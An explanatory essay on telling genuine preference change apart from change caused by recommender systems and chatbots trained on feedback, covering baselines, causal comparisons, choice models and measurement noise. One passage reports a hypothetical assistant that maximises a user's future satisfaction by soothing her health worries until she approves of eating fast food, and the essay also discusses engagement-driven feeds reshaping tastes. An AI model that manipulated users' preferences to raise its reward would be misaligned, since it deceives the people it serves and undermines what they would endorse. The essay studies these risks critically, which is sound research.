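# Separating genuine preference change from preference change caused by an AI system

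## Why behaviour alone does not show what people want

Many AI systems infer what people want from what people do. A news app picks articles based on a reader's past clicks, and a chatbot's developers adjust it according to which answers people preferred. Both are learning systems, meaning AI systems that adjust to people's behaviour or feedback. These systems also influence the people they learn from. Someone who reads more about politics this year than last may have come to care about it for independent reasons, or because an app kept offering political stories. A developer who cannot tell which happened will mistake the system's influence for information about the person.

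Recommender systems influence people through a feedback loop. The system shows a person some items, learns from their responses, and then shows more of whatever drew a response. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop as one in which people's choices determine the training data and the system's outputs influence later choices. Most recommenders simply learn to predict what people will respond to. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a scoring function that estimates how likely a user is to engage with each item, which the platform uses to put the highest-scoring items at the top of the feed. The feed code that the social network X published in January 2026 fits this description. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a single model uses each user's history of likes, replies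 and shares to rank posts, with no hand-written features.

Other systems use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result (the reward), and adjusts to collect as much reward as it can over time. A recommender trained this way can try to maximise clicks over a month, while a simple predictor aims at the next click. De Pasquale and colleagues consider such recommenders still largely experimental, although Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already pointed to work at YouTube and Meta with real gains in performance. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common method for chatbots, training on human feedback, in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of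 answers, then adjust the chatbot to make answers with high predicted reward more likely. They can also repeat both steps with fresh comparisons of the updated chatbot's answers, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, which puts the chatbot in the same kind of loop as the news feed.

### What a click leaves open

A preference here means a person's disposition to rank or choose among options, not any single click or rating. Exposure is what the system showed or said to the person, whether or not the person responded. A click depends on both. Nobody can click on an article that the app never displayed, so a missing click may reflect lack of interest or lack of opportunity. De Pasquale and colleagues list this ambiguity as exposure bias. People also give more attention to items near the top of a list, whether or not they are relevant.

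Even when we know what a person was shown, their choice does not determine the preference behind it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot learn both a person's preferences and how rationally they act on them from observation alone, without normative assumptions. For example, a reader who opens an angry political column every night may enjoy it, or may want to be asleep but be bad at stopping, and the click log would be identical in both cases.

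A user's preferences can also change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model this formally in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. At step t, the recommender has an internal model θₜ and shows items aₜ, and the user has interests μₜ and responds with clicks cₜ. The recommender's next model θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ, aₜ and cₜ, and the user's next interests μₜ₊₁ depend on μₜ, aₜ and cₜ. The log contains only a and c. If clicks on politics go up, the recommender's model θ may have moved closer to the user's unchanged interests μ, or μ itself may have changed.

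Jiang and colleagues also simulated the loop. Clicking an item raised the simulated user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it lowered that interest by the same amount. Under four of the five recommenders they tried, the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. The exception was a recommender that chose at random. Because they built the reinforcement into the simulated user, the result shows what the loop can do to people who respond that way, but not how many people do.

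Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give three possible explanations for an improvement in a system's predictions about its users. The system may have learned about the users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that score well. Many standard algorithms do not account for the last two. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, point out that matrix factorisation, a classic recommendation method, assumes one fixed table of how much each user likes each item and estimates the missing entries. An algorithm built on that assumption can only treat a change in a person's preferences as an error in its earlier estimates.

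There is field evidence that a deployed feed changes people's views as well as their clicks. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president. Because these are survey answers, they do not merely reflect what the feed offered people to click. The researchers found no significant change in partisanship or in hostility between the parties. Switching the algorithm off did not have comparable effects in the other direction, apparently in part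 because people kept following conservative activist accounts they had begun following under the algorithm. Removing a recommender therefore does not necessarily restore the views someone would have held without it.

### A worked example: politics on a news app

Suppose a news app introduces a recommender when politics accounts for 20% of clicks. Six months later, politics accounts for 35% of clicks among users with the recommender and 26% among a randomly chosen group that the company kept without it.

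The obvious calculation compares before with after and gives a rise of 15 points. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with this kind of comparison. A man had a headache yesterday, took nothing, and the headache stayed. Today he took an aspirin and the headache went away. He cannot conclude that the aspirin worked, because today's headache might have gone away anyway. The comparison is valid only if the untreated outcome would have been the same on both days, which he cannot check because he did not observe today without the aspirin.

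Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. Each reader has two. Y(1) is the share of clicks that would go to politics after six months with the recommender, and Y(0) is the share after the same six months without it. Only one of these outcomes happens, and the other is called the counterfactual. The effect on a single reader, Y(1) − Y(0), is therefore unobservable. From this angle, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe causal inference as a problem of missing data in *Causal Inference*. Researchers can often estimate the average causal effect, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across the population.

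Taking the two percentages as averages over readers, the randomly chosen group supplies the missing half of the comparison:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise among recommender users | 35 − 20 | 15 points |
| Baseline change in clicks | 26 − 20 | 6 points |
| Induced change in clicks | 35 − 26 | 9 points |

Baseline change is the change that would have occurred under whatever alternative the comparison group received. Induced change is the difference the recommender made relative to that alternative. The 6 points might come from an election campaign, or from ordinary life over the six months. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews many ordinary causes of preference change, including ageing, scarcity, and the act of choosing, since people often value an option more after choosing it. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of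 all these causes to the app.

The group must be chosen at random. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows why with a simulation in which a treatment makes 500 patients worse by about 0.5 on average. If a doctor knows each patient's individual effect and treats only those whom the treatment will not harm, treated patients do better than untreated ones by about 2.2. If the doctor flips a coin instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. Letting readers of the news app turn the recommender on in a settings menu could create the same bias as the first doctor's choices. The readers who turned it on might be those with a growing appetite for news, and the gap between the groups would mix their appetite with the recommender's effect.

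A recommender's apparent effect can depend on which comparison a study makes. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated shoppers and music listeners who took a recommendation with some fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves, while the recommender retrained at intervals. At any fixed probability, the variety in each person's consumption fell over time. Yet when the researchers compared final outcomes across probabilities, people who relied more on the recommender could end up with more varied consumption. Barlacchi and colleagues regard this apparent gain as illusory because variety was shrinking throughout. But the comparison across probabilities is the relevant one for judging what the recommender caused, because a decline that appears at every level of reliance is weak evidence about what the reliance contributed.

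The 9 points are an average, so every reader may have moved by 9 points, or a quarter of readers may have moved by 36 and the rest not at all. The figure also depends on what the comparison group saw instead of the recommender, since a different alternative could give a different split. It depends, too, on the two groups not influencing each other.

Above all, the 9-point difference is a difference in clicks, which can change without any change in preferences. Suppose readers are exactly as likely to open a political article as any other article they are shown. Politics' share of clicks then equals its share of the feed. If the recommender raised politics from 20% to 35% of the feed, its share of clicks would also rise from 20% to 35%, even if no reader's preferences changed. The comparison group would reach 26% in the same way if editors published more politics and its feed carried more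 of it. So the experiment establishes that the recommender changed behaviour by 9 points on average. A separate measurement is needed to tell whether it changed anyone's disposition to choose politics, given the same options.

### Two meanings of "genuine"

Suppose that measurement exists, and part of the 9 points turns out to be a real change in preference. People use "genuine" in two senses. In the first, a preference is genuine if the system did not cause it, so the baseline change is genuine and the induced change is not. In the second, a preference is genuine if the person endorses it, meaning that they would approve of the change on informed reflection, whatever caused it. A person can endorse a change that the system caused, or fail to endorse one that it did not cause.

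| | The person endorses the change | The person does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system caused it** | A taste for jazz that began with a music app's recommendations and that the listener is glad to have | A habit of watching outrage videos that grew with the feed and that the viewer wishes away |
| **The system did not cause it** | An interest in local politics that began when a parent joined a school board | A gambling compulsion that began among friends and that the gambler regrets |

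Cases like the jazz listener are common enough that Lankireddy and colleagues open with one, in which a woman finds her new favourite album through a recommender. Ashton and Franklin base their argument on this cell of the table. They note that some users welcome the shifts a recommender causes, and that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" for separating these from unwelcome shifts. A developer also needs to know people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A system that avoided all influence over this person would leave them with a preference they would rather lose.

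The columns are harder to fill in than the rows, because the system may also influence whether people approve of a change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves that better than nagging. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of how she changed, though she would have been horrified when she made the original request. Asking people whether they are happy with a change is therefore a poor substitute for knowing whether they would endorse it on informed reflection, which is hard to define and harder to observe.

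The philosophical literature has a third usage. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses "genuine value change" only for changes that do not come from learning or reasoning, such as drift or personal transformation. These changes leave a person's preferences different but no better informed, and they could fall anywhere in the table.

### Estimating the influence and deciding what to discount

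Two tasks follow, and they call for different kinds of evidence. The first is to estimate how much of an observed change would have happened without the system, and how much of the remainder is a change in preference. This is an empirical question, and better experiments give better answers. The second is to decide what to discount when training the system or judging its success. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues make a similar division. They ask designers to estimate the shifts a recommender would cause before releasing it, and then to evaluate whether those shifts are unwanted.

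Carroll, Dragan and colleagues observe that the usual engagement measures place no value on a change in preferences, so a recommender that completely overwrote someone's tastes would still score well as long as the person stayed engaged. On the news app, a team that trains on the raw log without deciding which changes to count still makes a choice, because it accepts the full 35%. A team that discounts all induced change aims for 26%, and so discounts the change in a reader who is grateful to have discovered politics as well as in one who cannot stop scrolling. A team that wants to keep only endorsed changes has to ask whether readers endorse the 6 points as well as the 9 points of induced change, and the experiment does not show this for either. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues provisionally propose trusting the shifts that would occur under a random feed and penalising large departures from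 them, and they accept that this will penalise some recommenders that are in fact safe.

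## Choosing what to compare the system with

The estimate that the news app induced 9 points of change holds only relative to the feed that the comparison group saw. The claim "the app made people more political" is incomplete in the same way as "Anna is taller". It needs a second term, the baseline policy, which is the alternative used to measure the system's influence. A policy is a rule for what to show or say in each situation.

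### Influence relative to inaction

Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a formal definition. They write θₜ for the parts of a person's state of mind at step t that affect how the person evaluates things. Over time the person follows a trajectory ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …). Chance plays a part, so a policy π gives each possible trajectory a probability. They then assume an inaction policy, written π₀ here, under which the system does nothing at every step. The policy π influences the person if

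P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

Under this definition, the system influences someone if their state of mind, θ, is likely to develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so telling someone about a train strike could count as influence. Restricting θ to preferences gives a definition of induced preference change.

The definition compares whole trajectories, so a change in timing counts as influence. If a music app leads someone to like opera at 20 rather than at 40, it has influenced them, even though they would eventually have liked opera without it. Preventing a change also counts, as when a feed keeps a reader interested in celebrity news after they would otherwise have lost interest. The definition covers both good and bad influence, including any difference, however small.

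A developer usually wants to know how large the difference is. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring the distance between the average preference at time t under the system and the average under a baseline. This gives a single number, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a feed moves half its readers 10 points towards politics and the other half 10 points away from it. The averages match, so the measured distance is zero, although every reader has changed. Comparing the full distributions would detect this.

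Inaction is easy to define formally but hard to identify in practice, because a feed has to show something. In one example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. They treat news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They still think the concept helps in theoretical analysis, and they advise extra caution about influence wherever inaction is especially hard to specify.

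Researchers who study algorithmic amplification have the same difficulty. The Knight Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines amplification as the reach that content gains beyond what it would have had under "some other neutral baseline algorithm". Tech Policy Press's *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* points out that a clear baseline or control group does not always exist. But the formula above works with any policy in place of π₀, neutral or not. There are at least six candidates.

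### The candidates

The simplest comparison is with the person's own preferences at the start. It requires only a measurement on the first day, not a second group of users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use it as one of their measures but call it "very crude", because people's preferences change all the time without a recommender. Using it means assuming that nothing would have changed without the system, rather than comparing the system with another policy. That assumption is rarely true over six months and clearly false for a twelve-year-old over six years. By this measure the ideal system would keep everybody exactly as they were, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues do not want either.

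Comparing the system with no system comes closest to the idea of inaction. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study in which people who went without Facebook before the 2018 US election consumed less news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Such a study measures the effect of the whole product, which is what someone deciding whether to use it would want to know. It cannot separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from the effects of friends' posts, notifications or the hours spent scrolling. People who leave an app also fill the time with something else, so "no system" means whatever they do instead. And because they produce no click data, researchers have to measure their preferences in another way.

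Leaving people alone is also a poor standard when their existing preferences are harmful. Kanwal and Tran give discrimination, addiction and violence as examples. An assistant that helped a compulsive gambler stop wanting to bet would show a large effect compared with no system. The measurement would be right, but a developer who treated every departure from the baseline as damage would wrongly conclude that the assistant had harmed the gambler.

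A random feed removes the recommender's choices while keeping the rest of the app. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use it in place of an ideal, an "omniscient" user who has direct access to all the content, can process all of it, and has full control over how their own preferences develop. A recommender's small and biased selection would not influence this user's preferences. Since nobody can collect data from such a user, the researchers settle for showing people random slates (a slate is the list of items on offer at one time), which at least prevent the recommender from steering them.

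The approximation is loose. The imagined user sees everything, while a real person on a random feed sees a handful of items, most of them probably dull. A random feed also has to draw from some catalogue. If 40% of the catalogue's articles are about sport, about 40% of the feed will be too, so publishers' decisions determine the mix instead of the algorithm's. In the simulation that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built, users form expectations about what the feed will offer and drift towards preferences it can satisfy, so the mix in a random feed shifts their preferences too. Many real users would also give up on a random feed, and those who stayed might be unusual.

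Chronological feeds are perhaps the most common baseline in studies of social media, according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues. Many platforms already have one, users understand it, and it does not learn from anyone's behaviour. The Knight Institute's *Exploring Algorithmic Amplification* gives it as an example of a "nonalgorithmic" system. But sorting by time still favours accounts that post often and whatever people post around the time a user logs in. The feed also depends heavily on whom the user follows, and on an app where people follow nobody it would be a stream of everything uploaded.

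Even with a chronological baseline, researchers have to decide what to compare. In a study of Twitter, researchers quoted by Tech Policy Press found no association between amplification and party membership when they measured amplification for individual politicians. The parties could differ, however, when each party's politicians were measured as a group.

Companies testing an update normally compare it with the previous version. This suits the decision of whether to release the update, and no user has to put up with a worse product than before. But small effects accumulate. Suppose a company releases ten updates in a row, each of which moves readers one point further towards politics. Every test shows a one-point difference, which the company may reasonably dismiss as negligible, but together the updates move readers ten points. This comparison also cannot detect influence that both versions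 share.

The last candidate is a human doing the same job. Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on context, and that for an educational system it may be a human tutor. Education is largely meant to influence pupils. If the system were compared with no teaching at all, a pupil's new enjoyment of algebra would count as influence just as a growing dependence on the software would. Comparing the system with a tutor shows whether it changes pupils in ways that ordinary teaching does not.

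A comparison with a human tutor still depends on which tutor is chosen. An excellent tutor, an average one and one the family could afford would have different effects, and for many pupils the realistic alternative is no tutor. Using a human baseline also assumes that the human's influence is acceptable. That assumption may be sound for a teacher with twenty pupils, but it is less obviously sound for a system that has the same effect on millions, because its quirks affect all of them, whereas the quirks of different teachers partly cancel out across a population.

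### The news app under two baselines

The choice of baseline can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the group at 26% had a chronological feed, and the six months fell during an election campaign, when the newsroom published political stories all day. The company also kept a second randomly chosen group on a random feed, which drew on the full archive and so contained much less politics. In that group, politics fell to 18%. To isolate the effect of the baseline, suppose also that all these percentages reflect readers' preferences and not just what each feed showed them.

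| | Chronological baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Politics share at the start | 20% | 20% |
| After six months with the recommender | 35% | 35% |
| After six months on the baseline | 26% | 18% |
| Baseline change | +6 points | −2 points |
| Induced change | +9 points | +17 points |

Both columns describe the same readers using the recommender, with the same preferences and history. Changing only the comparison nearly doubles the estimate of induced change. With the random baseline, the estimate exceeds the 15-point rise that the company observed, because under that baseline these readers would have drifted slightly away from politics.

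The two estimates are consistent because the chronological feed itself raised politics by 8 points relative to the random feed (26 − 18), which accounts for the difference between 9 and 17. An editor deciding whether to replace the recommender with a chronological feed needs the 9-point estimate, while a researcher measuring how far the recommender moves readers compared with showing them articles at random needs the 17-point estimate.

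A company can abuse this choice by picking the baseline that gives the most flattering result. If the previous version of the recommender would have brought readers to 33%, the company can also report an induced change of 2 points, and all three figures would be true. Naming the baseline before seeing the results prevents this. The choice also affects training, where a team discounting all induced change would aim for 18% politics under the random baseline instead of 26%.

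### If there is no uninfluenced preference to find

A large body of psychology suggests that in many cases people have no real preferences that a baseline could leave undisturbed. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering the question about it. On this constructive view, the preference did not exist before the question was asked.

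Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one:

- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When gamblers chose between them, they picked each about equally often. When the same gamblers named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the second about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second. This is probably because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments tried to eliminate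 the effect with real incentives and tighter controls, but mostly failed.

The pattern extends beyond gambling. In another study that Slovic reviews, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives. It is hard to say which result reveals what people want from road safety.

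Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences*, add that accidents can have lasting effects. In one experiment, people considered whether they would buy a bottle of wine at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, and then bid for it. Those with higher numbers bid more. In later bids for other bottles, they offered more for better wines and less for worse ones, so their bids seemed to reflect a settled taste even though the starting point was arbitrary. Ariely and Norton call this "self-herding", in which people observe what they did before, infer that they must have liked it, and do it again.

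If Ariely and Norton are right that people's actions help create their preferences, even a random feed, which has no aim, changes what people prefer. One reader happens to see a good article about cycling in the first week, clicks on it, and gradually becomes someone who reads about cycling. Another reader sees one about chess. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues cite Ariely and Norton when they acknowledge that their method assumes fixed preferences exist.

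The evidence that people construct their preferences has limits. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery, careers and gambles. Someone who has read the football results every Saturday for thirty years probably does not construct that preference again each week. Preference reversals also disappeared in experimental markets where people made repeated choices, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Ariely and Norton mention brain-imaging evidence that price labels on wine change activity in regions linked to reward and memory but not in those linked to taste. Some of the underlying preference may therefore remain.

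It is also unclear how long constructed preferences last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences which had shifted while people made a decision returned to their earlier level within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. This counts against the idea that a single accidental choice usually has a lasting effect on preferences. The finding is less reassuring about a feed, which can repeat its influence every day.

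Induced change is still a meaningful concept even if the objection holds in full, because the definition of influence compares two distributions, and neither has to contain anyone's true preferences. Two surveyors can agree that one hilltop is 40 metres higher than another without agreeing on where to measure altitude from. Similarly, if readers with the recommender come to prefer politics more than readers with a chronological feed do, the company caused that difference, even though both groups formed their preferences in response to a feed.

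However, this reply requires both groups to answer the same question in the same way, and the result may depend on the question. Kanwal and Tran describe elicitation as itself an intervention. For example, an app that keeps advertising huge jackpots might raise the prices people put on long-shot bets without changing which bets they choose. Researchers would then find an effect if they asked for prices, but none if they asked for choices. An estimate of induced change therefore depends on how researchers ask about preferences as well as on the baseline.

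Anyone who accepts this reply must also give up the claim that the comparison group's preferences are the authentic ones. Calling a change "genuine" in the first sense then means only that it would have happened under the chosen baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use "natural" for the way a person's preferences would evolve if the system did nothing, but that word suggests these preferences are more authentic, which the comparison cannot show.

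### Baselines that already contain influence

A comparison that begins today can only detect influence from today onwards. Suppose politics made up 12% of readers' interests before they installed the news app, and years of recommendations raised it to 20% by the time the experiment began. Both groups start with those 8 extra points, so the points cancel out when the company compares the groups. A chronological feed can also prolong the earlier influence, as on X, where people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

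Comparing users with their initial preferences can reverse the verdict on a system if they had already been influenced when measurement began. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a hypothetical user, Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist if the system shows him conspiracy content and returns to his former outlook if it does nothing. If measurement begins when Bob already believes the conspiracies, a comparison with his initial preferences implies that a system that keeps showing him conspiracy content has not changed him, while one that does nothing has changed him a great deal. A comparison with what would happen if the system did nothing implies that only the first system has influenced him.

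Other AI systems complicate the baseline further. People in a comparison group still use rival feeds, search engines and chatbots, and several of these may push in the same direction. Suppose a reader uses two news apps, and either one alone would raise politics to 35% of their interests, while with neither it would be 26%. If the first company removes its recommender, the reader stays at 35%, and the company correctly reports an induced change of zero. The second company gets the same result from the same test. Together the apps have moved the reader by 9 points, but neither company can detect this with its own experiment. To measure the joint effect, the companies would have to cooperate and switch off both recommenders for the same people at the same time.

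## Measuring whether a preference has changed at all

The 9-point gap on the news app is a gap in clicks. To find out how much of it reflects preferences, the company has to measure preferences separately from clicks, both among recommender users and in the holdout population (the randomly chosen readers it kept on the chronological feed).

### Why clicks change when preferences do not

The simplest reason people's choices can change without a change in preference is that their options have changed, as when a feed starts to carry more politics. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) isolates this effect by simulating users with no preferences. If the items they consume become more or less popular over time, the change cannot come from the users' preferences.

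Readers' choices also vary from one hour to the next, and some clicks are accidental. Someone who has just read four articles about the budget may pick a football report because they want a break from politics, even though they are as interested in it as ever. Someone else may open the politics tab every morning out of habit, long after losing interest.

Mood is harder to account for because the feed may cause it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful work could shift which chatbot answers paid raters favour. In its model, the probability that a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s)), where r is the appeal of an answer in that state and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The effects of raters' states average out over many ratings if those states vary independently around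 a stable preference, but not if most raters are under the same strain. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown that the shift happens. The same reasoning would apply to a feed that left most of its readers angry on the day a company measured their preferences.

New beliefs can make it hard to tell whether a preference has changed. A reader who learns that the council may close her daughter's school might start reading about local politics. Her preference among articles has changed, but what she wants for her daughter has not. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues list behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences as separate things that a recommender can affect. Researchers who want to separate beliefs from preferences have to ask about both.

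### A choice model with numbers

To get from clicks to preferences, researchers need a choice model, which is an assumed rule linking a person's preferences and the available options to the choice made. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use a version of the conditional logit model:

P(x) ∝ m(x) · exp(β · v(x))

P(x) is the probability that the person chooses item x, and m(x) is how much of the menu x takes up. v(x) is the value of x to the person under their current preferences, and β measures how reliably they pick what they value more. The sign ∝ means the right-hand sides are scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

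Suppose exp(β · v) is 1 for a political article and 2 for any other article, so a reader is half as likely to click on a given political article as on a given nonpolitical one. The app shows 27 articles a day.

| | Political articles | Other articles | Politics' share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 18 | 9 / (9 + 2 × 18) = 20% |
| Six months later | 14 | 13 | 14 / (14 + 2 × 13) = 35% |

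Five extra political articles a day are enough to produce the whole 15-point rise, with no change in v.

In this model, greater care can also look like a change of taste. If the same reader starts choosing more deliberately and β doubles, the 2 becomes a 4. On the original menu, politics' share then falls to 9 / (9 + 4 × 18), or 11%, even though the reader's values haven't changed. Choices alone reveal only the product of β and v, which is one form of the problem that Franklin and colleagues raised about inferring preferences and rationality together.

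It is hard to avoid assuming some choice rule. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues considered learning the choice rule and how preferences change from data at the same time, but the standard algorithm requires preferences to change linearly and researchers to know in advance how many hidden variables are involved. They see neither condition as realistic. In their simulations, a somewhat wrong choice rule still gave usable estimates of preferences, and the error tended to make predictions of choices worse, which a company can check.

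The logit rule wrongly implies that the ratio of clicks between two articles stays the same whatever else is on the menu. *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) lists well-documented exceptions, including the decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than C, draws people towards B. A company that used the rule to correct its click data for differences between two feeds would therefore introduce errors of unknown size, so giving both groups the same menu is safer.

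### The probe menu

A probe menu is a fixed set of options offered in the same way to every group. Suppose the news app shows all its readers the same 27 new articles on the same day, 9 of them political, in a random order. It also showed them a comparable set at the start.

| | Politics' share of clicks in the feed | Politics' share of choices from the probe menu |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
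| Holdout population after six months | 26% | 25% |
| Recommender users after six months | 35% | 30% |
| Difference between the groups | 9 points | 5 points |

The recommender changed which articles people choose when they have the same options, but the 9-point gap in clicks overstates this effect, which was 5 points.

Subtracting the probe gap from the gap in clicks does not give an exact split of 5 points due to preferences and 4 due to the menu, because the size of the probe gap depends on the probe menu. Under the logit model, the same readers would show a probe gap of about 2 points if only 3 of the 27 articles were political, and about 6 points if half were.

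The formula also multiplies preferences by menu, so the split depends on which one changes first. Given the probe results, the model implies that politics made up about 35% of the holdout population's feed and 39% of the recommender's. If the holdout readers received the recommender's feed, politics would take 29.5% of their clicks, which attributes 3.5 points of the gap to the menu and 5.5 to preferences. If the recommender users received the holdout feed, politics would take 31.1% of their clicks, which attributes 3.9 points to the menu and 5.1 to preferences. Each split is correct for its own order of changes. The calculation ignores habit and satiation, which may also contribute to the gap.

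People's answers to a probe menu still depend on the day they answer it. Readers who have just scrolled through an hour of election coverage may be sick of it, or worked up about it. Simon and colleagues found that some preference shifts fade within a week, so it helps to repeat the probe after a break from the app. The company also has to keep the answers out of the recommender's training data, or the measurement will alter the feed.

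### Surveys and choices made elsewhere

Surveys can measure attitudes that readers' choices from a menu of articles don't reveal. A company can ask readers whether they believe the election matters, whether they are tired of it, or, as outside auditors do, how they feel about particular posts in their feeds. But people adjust their answers. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *Research participation effects*, describe how participants guess what researchers hope to find, try to be good subjects, and manage the impression they make. A newspaper's readers may well overstate their interest in public affairs when the newspaper asks.

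Choices off the platform are harder to fake and depend less on habits formed inside the app. The company could offer every reader a free three-month subscription to one of six magazines, one of them political, and compare what the two groups pick. But this gives only one observation per person, and it measures interest in political magazines, which may not match interest in short political articles on a phone.

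### Repeated questions

All these measurements contain random error, and asking the same question twice shows how much. Suppose readers choose between two options, and 30% of the choices are politics. Perhaps 30% of readers always choose politics, or every reader chooses it 30% of the time. One round of answers cannot distinguish these cases. If asked again, all readers would repeat their answer in the first case, but only 58% would in the second (0.3² + 0.7²).

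Noise can hide a change in preference or make one appear where there is none. If one in five readers in each group picked from the probe menu at random, the observed gap of 5 points would correspond to a gap of 6.25 points among attentive readers. If one group answers less carefully than the other, there may be no real gap. Suppose attentive readers in both groups choose politics 25% of the time, but 60% of recommender users tap at random on a menu that is one-third political. Recommender users would then choose politics 30% of the time (0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 33.3), as the company observed. Repeating questions would reveal this, because the recommender users would contradict themselves far more often.

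In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Judgements that one answer was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called an answer "much better".

### Answers with no preference behind them

Some people may have no preference on a question but answer it anyway, so their answers are not noisy readings of one. Survey researchers call these non-attitudes. The classic evidence is Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

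*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the human responses used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training chatbots. It places these responses on a spectrum. Non-attitudes carry no information about what people value, and developers should exclude them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences, of the kind Slovic described, carry some information but may not hold in another context. Genuine preferences carry the most, although they too may be only half formed. Outside this spectrum, some responses are artefacts of a confusing task or a careless reading, which developers should address by fixing the task.

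To locate a response on this spectrum, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

- over time, by asking the same question again
- across wordings, by asking an equivalent question in different words
- across orders, by swapping the positions of the two answers
- across items, by asking different questions about the same underlying value

For the first three tests, an annotator's score is the share of repeated items on which the two answers match or, on a 100-point scale, differ by no more than about 15 points. None of the tests detects an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" while others read it as "emotionally supportive", because that annotator's answers are consistent.

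One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contained only inconsistent answers. The labels also rest partly on the researchers' judgement that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

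Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. On three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both requests asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated one of them 100 and the other 0. But the average ratings for that pair also differed by 15 points, so many annotators may have seen a real difference between the two requests.

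Filtering out inconsistent annotators appears to flip the majority verdict on harm for about one request in nine, though the most quoted figure is 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five people at a time, and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report in their appendix that, compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150, but only the first count measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

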